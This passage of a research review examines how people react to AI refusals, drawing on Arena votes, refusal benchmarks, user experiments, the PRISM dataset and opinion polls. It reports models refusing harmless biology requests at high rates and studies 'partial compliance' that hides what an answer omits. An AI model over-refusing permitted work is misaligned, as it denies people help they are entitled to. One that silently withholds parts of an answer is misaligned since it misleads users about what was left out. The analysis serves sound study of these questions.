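That is far more than the 7 points estimated above, partly because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, while removing the penalty would only give the model an ordinary chance of winning. The data also left out mathematics and coding, where refusals are probably rare, and some models refuse much more than others. So the average effect of refusals is small, but they can lower a cautious model's score substantially if it is judged mainly on open-ended conversation.

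These votes also affect models when developers train on them. A reward model trained on the Arena data picked the right answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25%. After researchers reversed 1,000 votes, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other abilities barely changed.

Voting takes almost no effort, so it helps to check whether refused users also behave differently. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared cases in chat logs where the same model refused one prompt but answered a nearly identical one, to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. Of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 points, and the other six showed no clear effect.

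In one of those six, users of GPT-3.5 seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent people retrying the same request, so sending another message doesn't necessarily mean the user was satisfied. Judging by the logs, though, some of the annoyance visible in votes seems to carry over into ordinary use.

### How often current models refuse

How much refusals lower a model's ranking depends on how common they are, and for recent models that varies enormously with the subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that shared a task but differed in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Each model answered each prompt five times,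 and a panel of other AI models classified the answers.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Much of that difference came from how often the models refused harmless requests. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while most of the other models refused fewer than 7%. Grok 4.20 best distinguished between levels of risk, refusing 3.0% of requests for the harmless targets and 81.7% for the riskiest.

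Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless requests, less than half the rate of Opus 4.7, although both refused all of the riskiest ones. The researchers think Anthropic's refusals reflect its whole service, including any separate filters, and not just the model. All three companies at the top of the list have since released newer models.

Nobody voted on these answers, and few people ask a chatbot to design proteins. If 1% of Arena prompts were of this kind and voters penalised refusals as heavily as Pasch found, a model that refused 94.6% of them would lose about 0.35 percentage points of overall win rate, while one that refused 0.1% would lose almost nothing. The two would be about 2 Elo points apart, so a general ranking would not show that the first model was nearly useless to a biologist.

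Refusal rates for everyday use are harder to find. Anthropic reports that safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions, but this isn't a refusal rate because a different model could then answer. *RefusalBench* also found that half of the 18 leading models often gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest requests. If voters treat such answers as they treated ethical disclaimers in Pasch's data, the penalty for caution may now be smaller than in 2023.

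### Correcting for length and style

Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, and a developer can produce those without making a model any more capable. In Pasch's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in length added 7.9 points to the win rate across all types of answer. In 2024 the site's operators introduced "style control", which adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c × d)))

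Here a and b are the two models' scores, d is the difference in style between their answers, and c is how much voters reward that difference. The site measures style by length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It estimates c and the scores together from the votes.

Suppose A and B are equally strong but A writes longer answers, so that c × d is 0.4. The formula then predicts that A will win 60% of the time. A would look like the better model without the correction, but the site attributes the extra wins to length and gives both models the same score.

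Refusals are usually short and plain, so style control attributes part of their losses to style and raises the scores of models that refuse often. But a refusal is short because the answer is missing, which is what the voter is unhappy about. Pasch's 37.5 points and the 31 points in the newer data both hold length constant, so they leave out whatever voters dislike about a refusal's shortness. Style control also doesn't adjust for tone. In the newer Arena votes, an informal, expressive manner and even flippant jokes helped an answer win.

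### How developers can game the ranking

A high ranking on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. The researchers found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

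Reporting only the highest-rated of several versions inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the measured ratings of 27 equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will average about 20 points above the versions' true level. That is nearly three times the number of points that, in Pasch's data, a typical model loses by refusing.

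Large companies also received far more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with published weights together got less than a third. Such data are useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

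In the best-known case, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but voters had judged an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta had released a different version to the public. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

These problems undermine the rankings more than they undermine the studies of refusals. Private testing changes which models look best, but it doesn't explain why a voter who sees a refusal next to an answer picks the answer. Those individual votes are better evidence of what Arena's visitors think of guardrails than whether a cautious or a permissive model ranks first.

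## Experiments on how people react to being refused

Arena's votes show that people dislike refusals, but the voters wrote the prompts, and some prompts are much more likely than others to make a model refuse. An experiment can separate the effect of the refusal from that of the request by giving different people different answers to the same question. In the main experiment of this kind, participants preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and they reacted less than half as negatively to a vague, general answer as to a flat refusal. Every question was harmless as written, though, so the experiment mostly measures how much people dislike over-refusal.

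### Five answers to the same question

Earlier work had compared refusals only with one another. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran one study of refusals due to technical limits and another of refusals due to company policy. They compared a brief denial with three longer styles, which they call factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

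Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added two responses that don't openly refuse:

- Direct refusal declines in a sentence, such as "I can't answer that."
- Explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gives only general information, and doesn't mention that it is leaving anything out.
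- Full compliance answers the question completely.

The researchers also gave participants a motive for each question. For example, one question was about which documents verify someone's identity, and the person asking was either a notary preparing for a signing or a would-be identity thief. GPT-4o drafted the questions and motives, and the researchers kept the 45 of 280 questions for which at least five of six annotators agreed on which motive was harmless and which malicious. They used 20 of these in the experiment, five for each of four kinds of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

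The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, one for each kind of risk. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious one. For half of the participants, the chatbots fully answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. Every participant saw each kind of refusal once (partial compliance counts as a refusal here), and the researchers rotated which chatbot gave which kind. This produced 3,840 judgments, 1,920 of full answers and 480 of each kind of refusal.

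After each answer, participants responded to ten questions on scales from 1 to 7. On the frustration scale, 1 meant "not at all frustrated" and 7 meant "extremely frustrated". The average scores below come from adding the paper's regression coefficients to its baseline for full compliance.

| Answer | Helpful | Satisfied | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
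| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance by 1.41, or 41% as much. On the other measures in the table, the negative effect of partial compliance was 26% to 39% as large as that of a direct refusal. Adding an explanation to a refusal raised its transparency score by 1.5 points but its helpfulness score by only 0.6, which makes sense because the user still doesn't have an answer.

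Participants also rated how likely they were to keep using the chatbot. The average fell from 5.49 after a full answer to 2.51 after one direct refusal. The effect on what people actually do is probably smaller. In the chat logs that Kireyev studied, refusals made users less likely to send another message in only about half of the cases.

### Whether the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive had a negligible effect. The kind of answer accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (eta squared = 0.219), while motive accounted for 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004).

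The figure for motive is so low partly because two opposite effects mostly cancel out when the analysis pools all kinds of answer. Participants with a malicious motive rated full answers as slightly less appropriate than other participants did (5.8 against 6.1), but they rated direct refusals as more appropriate (4.1 against 3.1). A better test of whether motive mattered is to compare cases where the chatbot treated the motive correctly, by answering harmless requests and refusing malicious ones, with cases where it did not. Appropriateness ratings were 0.38 points lower when it did not, with an eta squared of 0.013, which is about 30 times the figure for motive alone but still far below the figure for the kind of answer.

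In the researchers' own data, participants were more satisfied with all three kinds of explicit refusal when the motive was malicious than when it was harmless. Satisfaction with a direct refusal, for instance, averaged about 2.4 with a malicious motive and 1.7 with a harmless one. The researchers nevertheless write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. The mistake comes from a regression with 11 coefficients for only 10 combinations of answer and motive. Many different sets of coefficients fit such data equally well, so a single coefficient means little on its own, but the averages that the coefficients add up to are the same in every set.

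Whatever motive they were given, participants thought it more appropriate, on average, for the chatbot to answer fully than to refuse, even when they were playing a blackmailer or an identity thief.

Zheng and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the 0.219, that what models do shapes what people believe models should do. But participants were rating how appropriate the chatbot's response was, and it would be odd if five different responses all got the same score. Their answers to a separate question, about how far the chatbot should have complied, are better evidence. Participants who thought the chatbot had complied more also tended to say that it should have complied more, with a correlation of 0.44. That could mean that people adjust their standards to the behaviour they see, or that someone who has just read a good, harmless answer sees no reason to withhold it.

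### Nobody judged a dangerous answer

The questions included how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. The researchers also screened every answer to make sure none were harmful. A participant playing a blackmailer might ask how to research someone's family history, and a fully compliant answer gave ordinary genealogy advice. Participants could reasonably approve of that answer whoever was asking, so their ratings don't show that they would approve of a chatbot that wrote a blackmail letter.

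The malicious motives were also assigned roles, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character. Like Anthropic's red-teaming raters, the participants lost nothing if the chatbot refused. The harmless motives have the same problem. A person locked out of their own home would probably be much angrier about a refusal than a participant pretending to be a notary.

Each exchange also ended after one prewritten answer. In real use, people can rephrase a request or explain why they need the information, and a refusal that gives a reason makes both easier. The experiment may therefore understate the value of explained refusals.

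At the end, participants ticked which of the four kinds of request chatbots should refuse, or "none of the above". They were more tolerant of some kinds than of others, and ticked more than one option on average. This is consistent with their ratings, because a participant could want chatbots to refuse all four kinds as the survey defined them and still resent every refusal in the experiment. For example, the survey defined privacy violations as requests for private information such as someone's address or social security number, which is far worse than the experiment's question about how companies protect their innovations.

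### When the assistant doesn't know

Each chatbot in that experiment refused only once. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested repeated refusals that were technical rather than ethical. Their 599 participants each judged 18 responses to general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct, and others contained falsehoods that AI models had written at the researchers' request. One group saw no refusals, two saw a few and two saw many. In one group of each pair, the refusals came with a reason, either too little information or conflicting information.

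Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations made occasional refusals more satisfying but didn't help when refusals were frequent. Participants also thought that the answers of systems that sometimes refused were no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

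If developers went by user satisfaction alone, they would choose an assistant that makes something up over one that admits it doesn't know. But the questions came from a standard test of truthfulness, not from participants' own lives, so a wrong answer probably had no consequences for them. Someone who had acted on false legal advice might rate it differently.

### Whether partial compliance is honest

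Partial compliance did best of the four kinds of refusal, but possibly by misleading people. Zheng and colleagues define it as an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they describe the effect as an "illusion of compliance". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that its answer left anything out.

Participants noticed some of the difference between partial compliance and a full answer, rating partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant, compared with 4.18 points less for a direct refusal. But they rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons (4.41 and 4.25). They judged how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, and they could go only by what they saw, so an answer that hid its limits well would score highly.

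A vague answer does little harm if the user can tell it's vague. Otherwise, they may conclude that nothing more is known, or that the assistant can't do more, and stop looking. The locked-out job seeker who reads "I won't explain how to open a lock" knows to call a locksmith or search elsewhere. If they instead get three paragraphs about how pins and springs generally work, they might still be looking for the useful part. Under the definition of alignment used here, this kind of partial compliance trades some honesty for harmlessness.

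The obvious way to make partial compliance transparent is to give the same general information and add a sentence stating what the answer omits. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Their closest condition was redirection, which openly declined the request and offered information on a different, safer topic. It scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction than partial compliance, but either the admission or the less relevant content could explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with and without the added sentence would show how much of partial compliance's popularity depends on concealing the omission.

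### OpenAI's alternative to refusing

The safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5 makes partial help an explicit goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to judge how suspicious a request sounded rather than how dangerous the answer was. Its example is about pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. One prompt, worded like an engineering exercise, asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite it from a distance, and o3 gave detailed specifications. Another prompt asked for the same information but began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", and o3 refused.

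Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each new answer according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a policy restricts step-by-step lock-picking. Full instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of locks, with advice on finding a locksmith, might score 0.6 and 1, and its reward of 0.6 easily wins. Existing reward models had often pushed the other way, ranking partial compliance below every other kind of refusal.

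OpenAI's outside reviewers found GPT-5 more helpful than o3, but the two models differ in many ways, so OpenAI also compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in safety training. Both tests used 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the safe-completion model won 64% of comparisons, the same share that GPT-5 won against o3. This suggests that the change in safety training explains much of GPT-5's advantage on these prompts.

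The safe-completion model was more helpful without being less safe. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of its answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers.

The reviewers judged some of these answers dangerous, so this test is more realistic than one with only harmless content. But they hadn't written the prompts and didn't need the answers. When OpenAI asked them which answer they preferred overall, it also encouraged them to weigh helpfulness against the risk of enabling harm. A user who wanted to ignite the pyrogen might have preferred o3's specifications.

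Safe completions can be more open about what they withhold than the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. GPT-5's answer to the pyrogen prompt begins by listing what it won't provide, then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. OpenAI also rewards a transparent, well-reasoned refusal as a form of helpfulness. However, OpenAI's description of the middle option, general guidance, doesn't require the model to tell the user that it has withheld something. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a stricter version that keeps the refusal explicit and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

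### How newer models refuse

The one-line refusal that did worst in these experiments is becoming less common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16 models' responses to 200 harmful prompts. The models refused 77% of the time. About 23% of the refusals gave no reason, and these came disproportionately from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Across all models, 39% of refusals included some safer help.

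Li and colleagues classed only 4% of responses as partial compliance, but they use the term more narrowly than Zheng and colleagues, for answers that complete a recognisable part of the task. They would probably count much of what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance as a refusal with safer help attached. Zheng and colleagues also found that partial compliance, as they define it, was less common than other kinds of refusal in the nine models they tested.

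The share of refusals containing an apology also fell, from more than 90% for models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026. In the whole sample, 70% of refusals were justified by ethics, harm or the law, and only 6% by the company's rules. Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism could shame or provoke users, particularly in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where around 40% of refusals still described the request as wrong.

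That is plausible, and it fits Pasch's suspicion that Arena's voters find ethical refusals patronising. But no users rated the refusals in the study. Its only human data are labels that two of the researchers gave to 100 responses to check the AI classifier. Zheng and colleagues did collect ratings, but they compared refusals with and without a reason, not moral reasons with other kinds. A simple experiment could test this by refusing the same request with "this could hurt someone" for half of the participants and "our rules don't allow this" for the rest.

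## What people say they want, and what the same people rate highly

Votes and experiments record how people react to an answer, not what they would have asked for beforehand. In PRISM, the 2023 survey, 1,500 people described how an AI model should behave, and most of them also rated real answers. Participants rated the importance of safe AI answers at 80.5 out of 100 on average. When they rated real answers, however, they preferred long ones, marked down refusal language and gave almost no credit for words of caution. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because counting phrases such as "please be careful" is a poor way to measure what people mean by safe.

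### How PRISM worked

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited English-speaking participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Two of the groups roughly matched the UK and US populations in age, ethnicity and gender. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample leaned White, Western and educated. Only 10% were not familiar with language models at all.

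Participants first filled in a survey that asked them to write instructions for an AI model in their own words, then rate the importance of eight qualities on sliders. Each slider statement began "It is important that an AI language model", and the one for safety ended "produces responses that are safe and do not risk harm". They did this before talking to any of the models, so the models' responses could not have influenced their answers.

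Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to hold conversations, usually six each: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four unnamed models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. Unlike the laboratories' paid raters, they had no guidelines about what a good answer looked like. After each conversation, they scored their favourite opening answer on seven of the eight qualities and rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

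Two features of PRISM's design affect what it can show about guardrails. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't distort the ratings, but it still did. They also steered about 60% of the conversations towards values and controversies, so many of the refusals are probably cases of a model declining to give an opinion on, say, abortion. Only 0.06% of the text was toxic, and few participants seem to have asked for anything dangerous.

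### What participants wrote

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the written instructions. One researcher read all 1,500 and noted which of about 50 values each person mentioned, and whether the person wanted, opposed or had mixed feelings about each one.

People asked most often for truthfulness (49%), and nobody opposed it. Friendly helpfulness, usefulness and politeness followed, at 22% to 23% each, and 21% asked for protection from danger. Some of them wanted the model not to help terrorists or encourage self-harm, and five people cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Ten people had mixed feelings about protection, and nobody opposed it.

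Guardrails were a separate category, and people disagreed about them. Of the 162 participants who mentioned them (11% of the sample), 65% wanted them, 11% were mixed and 23% rejected them. As shares of all 1,500 participants, about 7% wanted guardrails, 1% were mixed and 2.5% rejected them. (The paper also says that 4% rejected them, which fits its own counts only if the mixed answers are included.) The other 89% didn't mention guardrails, so they can't be counted as for or against them.

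Objectors called AI answers "watered down" and guardrails censorship. Some wanted the truth even if it hurts, and others complained about political correctness or too much concern for people's feelings. People with mixed feelings tended to have more practical complaints. One said their own fiction had been flagged. Others wanted to adjust how strict the model was, or to see a warning they could override. One participant wrote that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had, paradoxically, reduced their own suicidal thoughts. The same person described a model refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

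Nobody opposed protection while some people opposed guardrails, and the coding probably explains part of this difference. Someone who wrote "don't help terrorists" counted as asking for protection, while someone who complained about censorship counted as rejecting guardrails, even if both had the same kind of refusal in mind. A person can also want an assistant that does no harm and think that current refusals are a bad way to get one.

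Participants who supported truthfulness were similarly split over what it meant. Some meant sourced facts and expert consensus, while others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or told the model to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". Advocates of aligned assistants and advocates of unfiltered ones could therefore both cite the 49% as support.

The question's wording may have favoured guardrails. Participants read that they could "instruct the model what behaviours or content you don't want to see", which invites restrictions, but the question didn't cover what the model should never refuse. On the other hand, people tend not to ask for things they already have, so participants used to a cautious chatbot might not have thought to request caution. Participants who had never had a request refused also had no reason to object to refusals.

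The counts are also less solid than they look. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The 0.49 is an average across all the values, so agreement about guardrails could be higher or lower. Only 38 people objected, so a few different judgments would noticeably change the 23%. The same caution applies to a finding about gender. Among people who mentioned guardrails, men were about 26 percentage points less likely than others to favour them, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers left out the mixed answers.

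### What the same people rated highly

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the sliders with the ratings. They used 29,347 answers to opening prompts, rated by the 1,396 participants who held conversations. The table gives the average scores for the seven qualities that participants scored both in the survey and after each conversation.

| Quality | Importance in the survey | Importance in choosing the favourite answer | How well the favourite did |
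|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Gives several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Safety came fourth in the survey, and participants disagreed about it more than about the three qualities above it. Their favourite answers scored higher on safety than on any other quality, yet safety was only a moderately important reason for choosing them. Participants may still have cared about safety, because a quality that nearly every answer has will look unimportant in ratings, however much people would miss it if it were gone. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and gets four harmless ones can't choose between them on safety.

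To find out what did raise ratings, Chen and colleagues had software measure 12 features of each answer, then estimated how much each one mattered:

rating = conversation baseline + model + position on screen + (weight × feature), added up over the 12 features

Each conversation has its own baseline, so the method compares only answers to the same prompt, rated by the same person. The weights below are in rating points per standard deviation, a typical amount by which answers to one prompt differ on that feature.

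| Feature of the answer | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |

These effects are modest. A participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, and the features, model and position together explained only about a quarter of the variation.

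The 2.14-point penalty covers both refusals and answers that mention being an AI and then carry on, because the software counted phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and "as an AI". Kirk and colleagues had separated the two in their own analysis and found that refusals lowered scores more than disclaimers did. The calculation also holds length constant and removes the effect of each model's general popularity, so a model that refused often and was unpopular for it would add little to the estimate. The 2.14-point penalty and the much larger penalties from Arena cannot be converted into each other.

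The penalty was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations on controversial topics than in conversations that could be about any subject. Perhaps people mind less when a chatbot won't take sides on immigration than when it won't help with an ordinary task.

After each conversation, participants wrote what was good, bad or missing, and software detected complaints about refusal or evasion from just 3% of them. This is probably an undercount, because an independent coder found that the same software had caught only about a fifth of requests for longer or shorter answers. If it missed as large a share of complaints about refusals, the true figure could be several times higher. Even then, most people who used these models for an hour or so apparently didn't complain about refusals.

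### Whether people know what they want

People who cared more about safety might still have rewarded cautious answers, even if the average participant didn't. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each feature vary with a person's priorities:

weight for this person = average weight + g × importance

"Importance" is how far a person scored a quality above or below the average of their own seven scores. A positive g means that people who say they care about a quality also rate answers with the matching feature more highly. The matching feature was caution phrases for safety, and the density of numbers and names for factual answers. The researchers planned this test before looking at the results. The average g across the seven qualities was 0.09, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

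They then replaced the text features with each model's reputation among other participants, such as how safe they thought its answers were. To keep people's own opinions out of the measure, the researchers calculated reputations from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half. When both measures were included in the same calculation, the average g was 0.00 for text features and 0.85 for reputations. So people who prioritised creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a model's reputation for a different quality, so general popularity can't explain all of it.

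Safety follows the same pattern, with a g of 0.88 for reputation and 0.32 for caution phrases. The 0.32 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But participants agreed less about which models were safe than about any other quality. Safety scores from the two halves of the sample correlated at only 0.35, compared with 0.53 to 0.83 for the other qualities. The 0.88 is evidence that people who say they value safety respond to something others also recognise as safety, though it's hard to say what.

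One explanation for the mismatch between sliders and text features is that people don't know what they want. Psychologists have long found that people describe the reasons for their own judgments imperfectly. The sliders also didn't help predict ratings. A statistical model that treated everyone alike predicted which of two answers a participant had rated higher with 65.8% accuracy. Adding the participant's stated priorities changed that by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method.

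The other explanation is that the text features were bad measures, and there is direct evidence of this for safety. The number of caution phrases in a participant's favourite answer had almost no relation to how safe they thought it was. The best predictor of this, though a weak one, was coherence, meaning the answer didn't break off mid-sentence or repeat itself. A count of warnings doesn't separate useful warnings from pointless ones, so there was little reason to expect safety-minded people to prefer answers with higher counts.

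Participants also seemed to know what they wanted on concrete matters such as length. Those who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations.

Poor measurement therefore seems the better explanation for safety, but it may not be the only one. Reputations average many people's opinions, so they are less noisy than a count of phrases in one answer, and some of their advantage could come from that alone. Chen and colleagues suggest having independent judges assess the answers directly, which would show whether safety-minded people reward answers that are safer.

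People can also know what they want and be unable to recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Those participants may have wanted the truth but not known enough about the subject to spot the errors.

Participants who gave safety a higher priority penalized refusal language slightly less. The penalty was about 1.7 points instead of 2.1 when a participant's safety priority was one standard deviation higher, but the difference could easily be chance. None of these results show that people who value safety want more refusals.

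### What polls find about restrictions

PRISM's participants judged answers to their own prompts. Opinion polls ask about rules for everybody, and there the support for restrictions is much stronger.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, commissioned the polling company YouGov and its partners to survey people in 33 countries in October 2024. In every country, a majority supported free speech in general, with average support across several issues ranging from 54% to 88%. Respondents were much less tolerant of AI-generated content. The think tank's director gives details in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an opinion piece for the American free-speech organisation FIRE. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country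 approved of deepfakes of politicians (realistic fake images, video or audio). According to the magazine Reason, 21.5% of US respondents approved of these deepfakes, and 53% supported government regulation of AI-generated speech.

The director and the think tank both oppose many such restrictions, so they had no motive to exaggerate public support for them. But the questions were about material that other people might see, such as a deepfake of a politician, which can harm people who never asked for it. When someone asks a chatbot how to open a lock, only that person receives the answer, though using it could affect others. Someone could therefore favour a ban on deepfakes and still be annoyed when a chatbot refuses to answer their own question.

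People can support restrictions on AI without trusting whoever sets them. In every country surveyed except Taiwan, the most popular choice was for governments and technology companies to regulate AI together. Yet only 15% of Americans in a survey by Anthropic said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Public support for guardrails therefore doesn't show that people support the particular ones a company has chosen.

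### When developers ask the public

Some developers have asked people about specific rules. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior.

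People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, which means the model's interpretation of the rules usually matched a typical participant's taste in answers. The 80% is not the share of people who approve of the rules, which participants didn't have to read. Some of the agreement may also come from OpenAI's earlier training of the model on data about human preferences, as the company acknowledges.

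Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Unfiltered assistants differ most visibly from mainstream ones on these subjects, so an average over all subjects is a poor measure of agreement on the disputed ones.

OpenAI changed some rules in response but held back on two changes that participants wanted. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) identifies these as allowing erotica for consenting adults and allowing political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI argued that participants had judged each answer on its own, without weighing wider risks such as harm to children or mass political persuasion. That is a reasonable objection to treating the rankings as a vote on policy, but it applies equally to the rankings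 that agreed with OpenAI.

In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public contributed to the written principles used to train a model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that only US citizens took part. The study therefore can't show whether people elsewhere would choose the same limits.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes a later interview study that reached far more people. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It received 80,508 responses in 70 languages from people in 159 countries. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* quotes one of the questions: "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

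Asking people what they wish for is a good way to learn what they hope for, but a poor way to learn how they feel about guardrails. People usually wish for something the assistant would do, such as handle paperwork or teach a language, and they would wish for fewer refusals only if they were already thinking about refusals. The sample is also self-selected, since everyone in it had an account with a company known for its emphasis on safety, and inviting more Claude users wouldn't fix that.

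### How wording changes the result

In PRISM, how much participants seemed to care about safety depended on the question. They rated safety 80.5 out of 100 on a slider, but when they wrote their own instructions, only 21% asked for protection from danger and 7% asked for guardrails. Someone could therefore cite PRISM to describe the public as either deeply concerned about AI safety or barely interested in it.

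Polls about AI and politics in the United States are just as sensitive to wording. In a Morning Consult survey for FIRE, 60% of voters said that AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. But in a FIRE poll in May 2025, 47% put free speech in politics first, even if it meant tolerating some deceptive content, while 41% thought it more important to protect people from misinformation. In the same poll, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. When FIRE asked a similar question in January 2026, 72% were concerned about laws on AI content being used this way.

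These answers don't contradict one another. Most people can think that AI-made falsehoods are dangerous and also that governments would abuse the power to ban them, so their support for restrictions will depend on which danger a question mentions. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, named the risk of censorship in its questions. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey about false information online in general, 55% of Americans supported government restrictions even if these limited free expression. Both surveys mentioned a trade-off with free speech, but only FIRE's asked about politics, where people may be more suspicious of government control.

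Survey answers also depend on who respondents imagine is using the chatbot. PRISM's participants often wrote that a chatbot's responses should be "age-appropriate" if children might see them. A parent who pictures a 12-year-old and an adult who pictures themselves could give opposite answers about whether chatbots should discuss sex or drugs, even if they agree on what each user should be able to see.

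A poll on refusals would be more informative if it specified the user, the request and the harm each mistake would do. For the lock example, pollsters could ask whether an assistant should explain how to open a front door without the key, given that most people who ask are locked out of their own homes but a few are burglars. They could then vary the proportion of burglars to find the point at which people change their minds.

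## Flattery and agreement in experiments and live product tests

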